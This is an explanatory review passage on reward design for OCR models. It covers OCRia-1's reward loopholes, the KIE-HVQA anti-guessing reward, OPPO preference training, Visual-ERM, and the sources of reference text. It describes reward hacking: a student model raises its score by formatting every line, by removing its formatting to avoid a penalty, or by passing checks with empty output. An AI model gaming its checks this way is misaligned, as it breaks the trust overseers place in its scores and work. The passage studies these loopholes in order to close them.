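A fixed rule can't misread a price, but a student may learn to satisfy it without transcribing the page well. In olmOCR-Bench, the header and footer tests check only that this text is absent, so an empty transcript passes all of them. A test that checks only whether "28.88" appears would pass a transcript that gives both 28.86 and 28.88.

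Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) describe in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* how they dealt with such loopholes while training OCRia-1, a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes documents. The reward has 34 parts. Some resemble olmOCR 2's tests, others give partial credit for text, table cells or chart values, and twelve penalize faults such as repetition, unfinished tables and excessive formatting.

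They tested each part on specially written answers before training, and found several problems:

- Some parts gave a middling score when there was nothing to compare. An empty answer could collect a quarter of the total this way, so these parts now give zero.
- An empty answer also has nothing in the wrong order, so a check on reading order has to require some content.
- A check that only counts items or labels gives a good score even if every item is in the wrong place.

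Other loopholes come from how the parts of the reward interact. The formatting tests check that bold text is marked as bold but don't penalize extra marks, so without a separate penalty the student could raise its reward by formatting every line. A penalty for unfinished tables can make the reward higher for leaving a table out than for stopping halfway through. Penalizing short transcripts can give an empty transcript a higher reward than one with half the page.

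Balancing the parts of the reward was also difficult. In one run, formatting became the largest influence within ten steps on how transcripts ranked, and the table scores got worse. When the researchers rescaled the parts so that they all varied equally, the student avoided the formatting penalty by removing its formatting.

These problems are easier to find in a rule than in an AI judge. A developer can calculate exactly what score a rule will give an empty page. The developer can run the same test on a judge, but the judge's score for one strange answer is less useful for predicting its score for the next.

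### A reward for leaving out unreadable characters

Rewarding a model for matching the known text can encourage guessing when part of that text is illegible in the image, as Tang and Shin acknowledged about their own training labels. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward designed to discourage such guesses and a benchmark, KIE-HVQA, to measure its effect.

KIE-HVQA has 400 test images of documents such as identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. The researchers located the individual characters of each answer and blurred or covered some of them. Several models then judged whether each damaged character was still readable, and people checked the results.

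The student has to list the clear characters and the damaged but still readable ones, then write the final text with a space for each unreadable character. In one example, the word "Beautiful" has its "e" partly covered and its "ti" hidden, so the correct final text keeps the "e" and replaces "ti" with two spaces.

A formula compares each of the three parts with the correct version:

reward = c₁ × similarity of damaged characters + c₂ × similarity of clear characters + c₃ × similarity of final text

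Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are fixed weights, and similarity is calculated as in the transcribe-and-compare check. If the last digit of 28.88 is hidden, the correct final text is "28.8" followed by a space. A student that guesses either 28.88 or 28.86 scores 0.8 on this part, so guessing the hidden digit correctly doesn't raise the score.

He and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples, whose reasoning came from GPT-4o and the language model DeepSeek-R1. They then used GRPO with the new reward. The last two rows of the table show versions trained with only part of that reward.

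| Model | Clear characters | Damaged characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Student, worked examples only | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| Student, full reward | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
| Student, clear characters only | 50.6 | 44.2 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
| Student, final text only | 51.1 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 53.1 |

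He and colleagues describe the lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o as an improvement in hallucination-free accuracy, but the reward accounts for only about 6 of those points, because the student was already 22 points ahead after training on the worked examples. Much of the rest probably comes from learning the unusual answer format. GPT-4o scored just 22.8 on characters that were fully visible, which is hard to explain by poor visual recognition.

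The gain from the reward is more convincing because it was close to 6 points on each of the benchmark's three image sources, while the student's scores on three sets of ordinary text questions hardly changed. The student's overall improvement is harder to judge because the published results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

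The partial rewards gave the most useful result. Rewarding only clear characters left the student 13 points worse on damaged ones than it had been after the worked examples, assuming this version started from the same point. Rewarding a student for reading visible characters evidently doesn't teach it how to handle those it can't see.

### Preference pairs and damaged documents

Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, used KIE-HVQA to test student models trained on preference pairs. Some of the 8,000 training samples came from RLAIF-V's data. The others came from TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in photographs, and the researchers used the RLAIF-V method to build pairs from them. The pairs therefore depend on AI feedback, and no rule checks the text.

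Their method, called OPPO, adds a second kind of comparison. It takes the preferred answer and pairs it with three versions of the image: one that magnifies the region the model attends to, the original, and one degraded with noise. Training makes the answer more probable as the image gets clearer. If r is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is than under the reference copy of the model, the added loss is

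loss = −log σ(β₁ × [r(magnified) − r(original)]) − log σ(β₂ × [r(original) − r(noisy)])

The idea came from cases in which a model attended to the right part of an image but misread it, such as reading the bus number 727 as 720. Zou and colleagues conclude that models often see the evidence but don't rely on it enough. Magnifying the region made answers more accurate, but it also gave the model more pixels for each digit, so the improvement could also have come from seeing the digits more clearly.

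The table compares the original model with versions trained by plain DPO and by OPPO. TextHalu-Bench is the set of hard-to-predict scene text from the earlier experiments on signs with extra letters.

| Training | KIE-HVQA, accuracy | KIE-HVQA, similarity | TextHalu-Bench, reading text | TextHalu-Bench, answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 59.7 | 19.4 | 33.2 |
| DPO | 29.0 | 42.5 | 20.3 | 35.0 |
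| OPPO | 31.6 | 47.4 | 21.4 | 34.9 |

Both methods improved results slightly on TextHalu-Bench but made them much worse on KIE-HVQA. Two other preference methods lowered accuracy there by 15 to 16 points, so the problem isn't specific to OPPO. Zou and colleagues suspect that the training made the model worse at following KIE-HVQA's long instructions. Another possibility is that the preferred answers were mostly complete and confident, while KIE-HVQA requires answers with gaps. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the judge misread anything.

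Comparing this drop with the gain that He and colleagues got from checking the text would be unfair to preference training, because their student was trained on KIE-HVQA's own task, unlike the students trained on preference pairs.

### A trained judge and a text rule with the same student

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *Visual-ERM*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to turn pictures of charts, tables and graphics into code, and compared three rewards: a rule that checks the code or markup, a general measure of image similarity, and Visual-ERM, a judge they trained for the purpose.

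A program first renders the student's code as an image. Visual-ERM compares this image with the original, lists the differences and rates the severity of each. The reward falls as the total severity rises, and code that fails to produce an image loses a further point.

The text rule for tables, tree edit distance, gave 0.92 to one table with misplaced headings and wrong numbers. Visual-ERM listed these errors. After training on tables, the students rewarded by the text rule or by image similarity did worse than the original model, while the student rewarded by Visual-ERM improved by an average of 2.7 points. On charts, the average score rose from 69.6 to 76.1 with image similarity and to 78.0 with Visual-ERM.

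This seems to contradict DocPO, in which Wang and colleagues improved tables with tree edit distance. But the two studies used different students and training data, and DocPO's version of the distance counts errors in a table's structure twice as heavily as errors in its contents. Together, the results suggest that a reward needs both the correct text and a sensible weighting of errors.

Visual-ERM is also an unusual judge because known text helped shape it before it graded anything. Its training examples included planted errors and mistakes that weaker models had made on their own. GPT-5-mini labeled the differences, and the researchers filtered the labels partly by comparing them with the correct code. Visual-ERM also compares two pictures, which makes a wrong number easier to spot than when a judge has only a picture and a written answer. Liu and colleagues report overall scores for tables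 and charts, so their results don't show which reward best prevented misread digits.

None of the experiments described here trains the same student on the same pages twice, once with an ordinary judge's verdicts and once with a check against known text, and compares the number of misread characters. Such a test would need both sharp and damaged pages, because the judge would mainly have to detect the student's errors on sharp pages but could also make the same errors on damaged ones.

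### Where the correct text comes from

Exact text is easiest to get for clean pages. A developer can generate a page from code, as Poznanski and colleagues did, or use the source files of scientific papers, as Taghadouini and colleagues did for some of LightOnOCR-2's early training. Many digital PDFs also store their text. A crumpled receipt or an old scan has no such record, so a person or a program has to transcribe it first.

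PP-DocBee's developers used an OCR engine to help make training questions for their model, which answers questions about documents. If an engine used this way misreads a character, the error may end up in an answer that a model is trained to give.

More often, another vision-language model reads the text. Qwen3-VL-235B transcribed much of the data for LightOnOCR-2's early training. When Qwen3-VL-235B misread scrambled words, it often restored the usual spelling, so a model trained on its transcripts can learn to do the same before reinforcement learning begins.

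Model-written text can also enter the reward itself. OCRia-1's reinforcement learning used 11,234 pages, whose reference texts came from the following sources:

| Source of the reference text | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| A model that saw only the page image | 50.0% |
| The program that generated the page | 32.7% |
| A model that also used the PDF's stored text | 10.9% |
| The PDF's stored text alone | 6.4% |

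For half of these pages, the "correct" text is one model's reading of an image. If that model reads 28.88 as 28.86, the formula will penalize a student model that reads the price correctly. The shared misreading then still affects the reward, even though a rule has replaced the judge, because the error is in the reference text.

For the initial supervised training, Rangapur and colleagues had a second model check the transcripts against a list of common faults, including misprints that the first model had corrected and page numbers it had invented. They also compared transcripts with the stored text of digital PDFs. Scans have no stored text, so a larger model reviewed all of them, and people saw only the pages where its corrections failed.

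They also looked for pages from which the student had little to learn. They had it transcribe each candidate page eight times, and on 6,096 pages the eight results agreed. The student was already right on 4,713 of these and did badly on 1,215. On the other 168, less than 3%, the reference looked wrong, but this count would miss errors shared by the student and the model that wrote the reference. If both misread a number as 28.86, the page would count as one the student had already transcribed correctly.
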